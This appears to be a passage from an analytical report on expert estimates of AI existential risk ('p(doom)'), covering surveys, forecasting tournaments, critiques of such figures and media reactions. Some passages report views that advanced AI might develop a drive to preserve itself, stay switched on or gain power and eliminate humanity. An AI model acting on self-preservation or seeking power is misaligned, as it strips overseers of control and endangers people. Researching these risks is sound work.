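AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers about both. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe its 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They believed it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading conferences and journals. It had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Bengio took part and let AI Impacts publish his name. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has since published a version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues under the same title.

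The median participant thought it about as likely as not that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Participants also estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what philosophers mean by an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts randomly gave each of them one of three versions of this question:

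| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The often-cited figures of 5% and 14.4% are the median and mean answers to the last question. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, and the mean is their total divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 72 / 5 = 14.4%, because the highest answer makes up three quarters of the total. If that answer were 90%, the mean would rise to 21.6% and the median would still be 5%.

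The real answers were lopsided in the same way. For the 100-year question, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points. The bottom of that span must be between 0% and 5%, so the top must be between about 20% and 25%. At least a quarter of the participants therefore gave roughly 20% or more.

The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful to someone who wants a probability of her own and trusts all the researchers equally because she has no idea which of them is right. Reporting only the mean makes the typical researcher seem almost three times as worried as he is, but the median alone doesn't show how worried the most worried quarter are.

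### How much the wording matters

Respondents gave a higher probability for the second question in the table than for the first. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to catastrophe. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical difference that random sampling alone would produce), so the difference probably isn't due to chance. The medians in AI Impacts' 2022 survey were also 5% and 10%. Perhaps a specific route to disaster is easier to imagine than disaster in general, and so seems more likely.

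Another question in the 2023 survey asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. This mean was lower than in the other questions, although assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise it. Participants may have given extinction a lower probability here because they had to consider good outcomes at the same time.

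Wording affected forecasts of progress even more. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

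Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events gave much lower answers, and different ways of asking produced estimates almost a million times apart. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues add that participants who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher figures, so seeing such odds probably wouldn't lower their answers as much, but nobody tested this on the researchers.

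The participants are experts on AI, not on forecasting. In 2023 they expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems that leading mathematics journals would publish. Within three years AI was solving problems that had been open for decades, the Los Angeles Times reported. That error is a reason not to treat their extinction figures as measurements, though it doesn't mean those figures are too low.

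### Who replied

Because 85% of the people invited didn't respond, the survey's results could easily be skewed if those most worried about AI were the most likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this didn't happen to any great extent. The invitation said the survey was about the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

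AI Impacts also asked participants how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

People who had barely considered the question gave the same typical answer, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the figure, but it also makes the figure less impressive, since some of these people may simply have picked a small round number. Selection could also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, though someone who expects AI to be powerful may also fear the results.

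### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the median estimate for the probability of extinction or permanent severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, based on 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied.

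The typical researcher did not necessarily become twice as worried between 2023 and 2024. The median was already 10% for one of the three questions in 2023, so medians can be compared only between identical questions. The means, 14.4% to 19.4% in 2023 and 18% in 2024, suggest a much smaller change, if any. The 2024 figures also can't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the other incidents of 2026, because researchers answered long before then.

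More AI researchers may favour a slowdown now than in 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% thought slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different people different questions, though, and a person can want a slowdown because of job losses or disinformation without having a high p(doom).

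Some recent studies give probabilities of "catastrophe" much higher than 5% because the term covers much less severe events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants typically give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if nothing much changed. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. A financial crash could cause such losses without threatening humanity's survival.

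The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered a still smaller event, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause such an event by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave 70%.

Multiplying the Delphi study's results together is not a sound way to get a p(doom). If its 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The experts in the other study gave only 62% for a similar or smaller event over almost 25 years. The risks may overlap heavily, so that one disaster would count under several headings, or people may overestimate each risk when they consider it separately.

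Estimates depend on who is asked as much as on which event they are asked about. Smartmania describes a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so their figures can't show what most employees of these companies think. Their reasons are still worth hearing because they have inside knowledge.

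### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why estimates differ. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked how strongly they agreed with various statements but did not ask them for a probability.

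He found that opinions tended to cluster into two groups. People who saw AI as a tool that its users could control tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others exaggerated the risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. LeCun's arguments are closer to the first view, and Hinton's to the second.

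Field also asked about technical terms from AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it. His detailed results are less striking, since 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had only heard of it or didn't know it at all.

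People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think that the risks were overstated (correlation −0.23), but familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The relationship was clearer for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

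Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and the sample included about ten people who work on it. His experiment gives the idea little support. He randomly assigned participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, since only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is far less than knowing the subject.

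Ignorance of the arguments can't explain the laureates' disagreement in any case, since LeCun has debated them in public.

Field's results also show that agreeing with a warning reveals little about the probability someone assigns to a catastrophe. Of his participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who did could consistently put the risk at 2%, consider that worth worrying about, and think Hinton's figure is far too high.

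His survey had a much smaller sample than AI Impacts' and a response rate of about 10%. He acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

### Whether the laureates' split mirrors the field

Hinton's 10% to 20% and Bengio's 20% are higher than the typical researcher's answer but not unusual. In the 2023 survey, both would have been above the median of 5% for the 100-year question and no higher than the 75th percentile. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of participants put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more, compared with two of the three laureates.

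LeCun's estimate is harder to compare with the survey results. Field calls it "effectively zero", but in his reference list he describes a 2023 post by LeCun as a p(doom) below 1%. About 42% of AI Impacts' participants gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of less than 5%, but that group includes people who said 4%, which is 400 times the 0.01% often attributed to LeCun. Many researchers agree with him that the risk is low, but that doesn't mean many would agree that an AI catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid strike.

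Researchers are less neatly divided than the laureates' public quarrel suggests, and many combine opinions that the laureates hold separately. In the AI Impacts survey, about 68% thought good outcomes from very powerful AI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. About 55% thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, a view similar to LeCun's. Participants also rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely of 11 traits that AI systems might have by 2043. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, as Hinton and Bengio do.

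None of these surveys can show how many researchers think the question has no sensible numerical answer. When a question asked for a number and someone answered in words, AI Impacts deleted the answer unless the number was obvious, so it would have deleted a reply that nobody could possibly know. That can't have happened often, because nearly everybody who saw a question answered it. But people can give a number because a form asks for one without thinking the number is worth much.

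Researchers who object to such surveys may also never start them. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that objectors could be around 10% of those who didn't reply, though AI Impacts doubts it. At that rate, if 1,000 people were invited, about 150 would reply and 850 wouldn't, including 85 objectors. If the other 765 would have answered like the people who replied, and each objector counts as 0%, the median for all 1,000 is the answer at about the 45th percentile of the actual replies, which AI Impacts says is still 5%.

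Counting people who object to giving a probability as if they had answered zero favours the sceptic, because some of them are extremely worried. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, criticises giving a single p(doom). A high figure might mean that people can't prevent a catastrophe, or that they could but won't. If listeners assume the first when most speakers mean the second, they may stop trying to prevent a catastrophe that could have been avoided.

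## Whether a figure without data or a tested model tells us anything

Nobody has worked out the probability of an AI catastrophe from a record of similar events or from a model that has passed any test. A figure given without either still shows what someone believes and how strongly. But it is only weak evidence about AI itself, because nobody can check whether the people who give these figures are good at estimating this risk, and even ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone check.

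### Past cases and models

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, argued in detail against the figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accept researchers making such forecasts and companies using them, but they object to governments relying on them, because a government that limits people's freedom owes those people an explanation. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everybody would ask for the evidence.

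They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable model of how the event would happen, or a record so good that people trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Somebody has to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of a possible Greek exit from the eurozone. No country had ever left, and a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

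To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, people have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anybody will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The comparisons in the laureates' debate have the same weakness. LeCun's turbojet, a machine that engineers learned to make safe, suggests a low risk, while the orangutan, an animal that met a cleverer species, suggests a high one. No data show which comparison fits AI.

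A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. So when LeCun calls an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid catastrophe, he is comparing a risk scientists can't calculate with one they can.

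With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show whether people would stay in control of the AI.

A formula alone does not make a tested model. Bengio's four-part scheme multiplies probabilities correctly, but those probabilities are guesses. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on how the forecaster treats that uncertainty.

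Some models take experts' guesses as their starting point. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers what it calls "rough numerical guesses" and designs its scenarios to be consistent with published estimates. One scenario, "Nothing Ever Changes", gives a risk of 0.38%, the typical answer among superforecasters. Anyone who cited this scenario as independent support for 0.38% would be counting the superforecasters' opinion twice.

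### Why a good record doesn't settle it

Without past cases or a model, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that excellence at predicting elections doesn't show any skill at predicting alien landings, and that an AI catastrophe is just as different from anything in a forecaster's track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimating rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event on their lists, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One forecaster reports them exactly. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts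 with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable".

Comparing two forecasters doesn't always take so many events. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters have different lists of events, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does, and partly because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Large errors can be detected with even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her figures are probably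 too high, because the chance of that result would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if they were right.

But nobody has a list of 300 rare events that resemble an AI takeover. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about p(doom), even though forecasters could test their skill at rare events in general.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. These reasons are plausible, but they don't show how large the bias is.

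### What the objection leaves open

The case against the figures applies to an estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 20%, so someone could accept it and still be terrified of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event, and they allow that better evidence might one day justify one for an AI catastrophe.

They go further on policy, writing that governments should not restrict AI development because restrictions are unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

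Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle in a democracy, but it concerns who has to persuade whom and doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. The principle can also put the burden on AI companies, since they may be exposing people to a danger they never agreed to. Drug companies, similarly, have to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

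### Jensen Huang's zero

Huang made the objection more briefly on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, on 23 September 2026. When Klein asked about Hinton's estimate, Huang said it was not based on science or research, and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

Huang is right about Hinton's figure, because Hinton himself calls it a gut feeling and his Nobel Prize doesn't make it a measurement. But Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* reports that in a CBS interview a few days earlier, Huang had put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0 per cent". Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance* reports that he told CBS that warnings of extinction were "not grounded in science".

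Huang's 0% doesn't meet his own standard, because he has no more past cases than Hinton and no better model. Taken literally, 0% is a much bolder claim than 10%, because a person who is completely certain can't change his mind without contradicting himself, whatever evidence he later sees.

Huang may only have meant that the chance is too small to worry about. That is easier to defend for the period before 2030 than for the whole future, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. Hinton usually gives his range for a longer period or without specifying one. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% before 2030 and 15% over 30 years could consistently agree with Huang about the period before 2030 and with Hinton's range. But to defend even 0.1%, Huang would have to explain why AI won't become dangerous that soon, which is the kind of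 prediction he tells others to stop making.

Jensen Huang has an obvious commercial interest, as Hinton pointed out in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Eastern Eye puts Nvidia's market value at around $5.3 trillion. Huang replies that Nvidia's success depends on its customers using AI safely.

Huang also proposed a drastic measure that doesn't require a p(doom). *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Klein that if AI companies say they have no way to contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He also supports outside safety auditors, who can check whether a test environment is secure without knowing the probability of extinction. This approach works for failures that people can detect and survive, but not for one they discover too late.

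### What a credence can tell a listener

One reply to the sceptics is that they misunderstand what kind of number a p(doom) is. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that should change with evidence. On this view, people can state a probability without measuring anything first. That answers those who call such a number meaningless, but not Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that people can have degrees of belief about AI and ask why a government should act on them.

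A person's degree of belief is good evidence about the world if experience has trained their judgement. A mechanic might listen to an engine and give it a 30% chance of failing this month without being able to explain why. Her figure is useful because she has heard thousands of engines and found out which ones failed. Hinton has no such experience of AI takeovers, so his figure mostly shows how convincing he finds the arguments.

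A reader who can't follow the technical arguments can still learn from a figure without data or a tested model that someone who can follow them takes them seriously. But LeCun can follow them too, and he calls them ridiculous. Their disagreement mainly shows that understanding neural networks isn't enough to settle the question.

A number can fail to make clear even how worried somebody is, because people interpret the same number so differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Still, anyone who hears Khan's 15% can see that her optimism is unusual.

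*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stating numbers makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who was right about AI progress. This helps with forecasts about next year's systems but not with a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to score it if it came true.

### Acting without a number

A government that declines to state a probability still acts on one. The safety rule costing $1,000 per person is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no minister has mentioned a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, which avoids the problem when a measure is cheap or has other benefits. But the government still has to accept or reject a costly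 measure, such as a long halt to development.

A reader of their essay pointed out a difficulty that also affects Bengio's threshold argument. To decide whether to build a defence against asteroids, people can ask how likely an impact is if nobody does anything. The same question doesn't work for AI, because if nobody does anything, no AI gets built and there is no risk. Imagining that companies make AI more capable without making it safer doesn't fully solve the problem, since some safety work is part of making products do what customers want. Two people may therefore disagree about the risk "if nobody acts" only because they include different amounts of that work.

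Hinton instead replies that low figures are no better founded than his. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he told the BBC that people can't estimate the risk because they have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are, but he rejected 1% as too low.

Hinton's position sounds inconsistent, because someone who can't estimate a probability would seem unable to rule out 1%. The best defence of Hinton is that being 99% sure of anything takes knowledge, so a person who knows little about how a machine works shouldn't be that confident that it is safe or that it is deadly. Nolan reported that Hinton has also said the probability is very likely less than 99%.

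Ignorance doesn't always justify a middling probability. People know almost nothing about alien civilisations, but that is no reason to put the chance of a landing next year above 1%. The right figure depends partly on whether a catastrophe is one of a few broad outcomes or one specific scenario among many. Hinton thinks a system much smarter than people, with goals nobody knows how to control, could easily end up getting rid of humanity. LeCun thinks a machine would take over only if somebody designed it specifically to do so. Neither man has a better claim to be scientific, so a reader choosing between a low figure and a middling one has to judge their arguments about goals and control.

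### What ten years of survival would show

Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Ten years pass and nothing happens. The first person had given this outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second had given it 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first was right rather than the second are multiplied by

0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91.

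An observer who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the 10% forecast a probability of about 48% instead of 50%. If both people repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take 32 decades without a catastrophe to bring the odds against the 10% forecast to 20 to 1. (This assumes that the risk stays the same from one decade to the next, which nobody expects.)

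| Forecast of a catastrophe within ten years | Probability it gave to survival | Odds against the 1% forecast after survival, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

According to Axios, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would all but refute that forecast if it covered those years. But they would barely distinguish Hinton's 10% from 1%, or 1% from the 0.01% often attributed to LeCun. Anyone who says in 2036 that the warnings were wrong because everybody is still alive will be making a very weak argument.

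A catastrophe would favour the 10% forecast over the 1% forecast by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

### Forecasts people can check sooner

Smaller events can provide evidence for one side over the other much sooner, if the two sides give them different probabilities. The best example from a laureate is Hinton's forecast of an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he told the *Guardian* that he meant an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or stops the financial system for a week, not a nuclear accident.

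As an illustration, a worried person might give such an event a 60% chance by the end of 2027, and an unworried person 10%. If nothing happens, the odds in favour of the worried person's view are multiplied by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. In the previous example, it would take 85 years of survival to change the odds that much. If the event happens, the odds are multiplied by six.

Hinton's forecast is too vague to score this way. He doesn't seem to have given a probability, and it is unclear how large the power cut would have to be. In Mediafax's Romanian translation he says the event *will* happen, while in the Hungarian version in 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) he says it *may*. If he only said it may happen, he wouldn't be shown wrong if 2027 passed without such an event.

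A power cut caused by an AI attack would also be only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. It would show that such attacks can do great damage, which is part of Hinton's case, but a sceptic might blame poor security, as LeCun does with the attack on Hugging Face. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to interpret the outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they warn that defining a milestone clearly can make it trivial. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

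### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether discussion could bring people's estimates closer together. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed the questions within their own group and later in mixed groups, before forecasting again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

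The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not reward participants for correctly predicting extinction, so it rewarded them for predicting one another's answers to the long-term questions. It hoped that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate, but the two groups' estimates mostly did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

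| Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The typical AI specialist put the risk about eight times as high as the typical superforecaster did. FRI reported that few people changed their minds, even though it had offered them money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anybody might come up with. They also worry that in future tournaments, people rewarded for guessing one another's answers may start from these published medians, which would bring the estimates closer together without anybody having learned anything.

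Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the shorter-term questions, which resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on them overall.

Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models actually reached on three tests:

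| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Each result favours the specialists by between 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. If the three were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 17 to 1. But all three stem from the same rapid progress in language models, so the true ratio is smaller. It is still much stronger evidence than ten years of survival could provide for choosing between a 10% forecast and a 1% forecast.

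The results are a good reason to trust specialists more about how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. A superforecaster who expected slow progress should now raise his estimate, but he might also have thought that people could control very capable AI, and a mathematics test has no bearing on that.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

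If a sceptic is consistent, his present estimate must equal the average of his possible future estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. This limits how much he can expect to change his mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. He can doubt that any question will change his mind without being stubborn, but he should be able to name an unlikely event that would change it.

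### What expertise in neural networks covers

According to Dina, Huang told Klein that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, and called this a prediction that had proved wrong. Such advice depends on two predictions, and the first can be right even if the second is wrong. The first is that neural networks will learn to read medical scans well, which is within Hinton's field. The second is that hospitals will then need fewer radiologists, which depends on what else radiologists do, who is liable for mistakes and whether patients accept a diagnosis from a machine.

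A p(doom) combines the same two kinds of prediction, as Bengio's four-part scheme shows. The laureates' expertise counts for a great deal on whether a training method can produce a system with harmful goals, because that is a question about neural networks. It also covers what current systems can do, how they fail, and how copies of a network share what they have learned. But whether somebody will misuse a superhuman AI, and whether the world's defences will hold, depends mostly on governments, companies, armies and criminals. Inventing deep learning doesn't make anybody an authority on those defences, and confidence in them makes a large difference to Bengio's result.

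The same limit applies to LeCun. He speaks as an expert when he says that language models can't plan well or that a system could have guardrails built into its objectives, but his claim that nobody would deploy a system they couldn't make safe is a prediction about how companies will behave under competition. He and Hinton know something about this from their years at Meta and Google, but so do many people who have never trained a neural network.

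Expertise doesn't guarantee good forecasts, even about the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite earlier research in which specialists predicted events in their own fields less accurately than trained forecasters did. In FRI's follow-up, specialists did as well as superforecasters overall and better on the three AI tests, but both groups had given the actual scores a probability below 50%. Hinton and LeCun have both had to revise their expectations, Hinton about when general-purpose AI would arrive and LeCun about how well language models would work.

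It would help if each laureate gave separate probabilities for the steps leading to a catastrophe, as Bengio did in 2023. If Hinton and LeCun disagreed mainly about whether training can control a system's goals, experiments on AI systems could bring them closer together. If they disagreed mainly about whether companies would stop in time, they would learn more from people who have studied how companies and regulators handled other dangerous technologies.

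## How the figures affected the standing of AI risk with the press, the public and politicians

Warnings that AI might cause human extinction had reached newspaper headlines and a prime minister by May 2023, before Bengio gave his 20% or Hinton his 10% to 20%. The percentages later gave journalists something short to quote, which they sometimes got wrong. It is harder to tell whether the percentages made AI risk seem better supported by science, because a famous name or an alarming incident nearly always accompanied them.

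### 2023: famous names without a percentage

The Statement on AI Risk mentioned extinction but gave no probability. The New York Times put "Risk of Extinction" in its headline and attributed the warning to industry leaders. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. Reporters asked the White House press secretary about it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their names were evidently enough to draw this attention.

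Leaving out a percentage didn't stop people from misunderstanding the size of the risk. The signatories had said only that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but a Washington Post headline described the risk as "on par with nukes". A reader could easily take that to mean an AI catastrophe was as likely as nuclear war.

It also didn't protect the signatories from objections later made to the percentages. Critics said the danger was speculative, scientists should work on known harms, and companies benefit when the public overestimates their products. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies those harms, pointed out that some of the people raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in AI companies.

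At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. About 67% of the audience agreed beforehand and about 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains support.

The win was narrow, and nearly two thirds of the audience still saw AI as an existential threat after hearing them. The vote didn't measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Someone who put the risk at 1% could vote for the motion because they considered that far too high, or against it because humanity would almost certainly be fine.

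The speakers were also partly answering different questions, according to *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on the event. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because researchers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the risk so that researchers would solve it. The commentary compares LeCun to an onlooker who notices that fires rarely spread through cities, and Bengio and Tegmark to a fire chief who has to keep it that way.

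The commentator thinks Mitchell would accept that there was a risk of extinction only if a mathematical model, already checked against data, supported it. He replies that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year, nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe out humanity, but it would be absurd to call it negligible. This is a good answer to the demand for a model, but it doesn't show that AI resembles the fleet. The astronomers can see the ships, whereas Mitchell denied that anybody could see dangerous AI coming in the foreseeable future.

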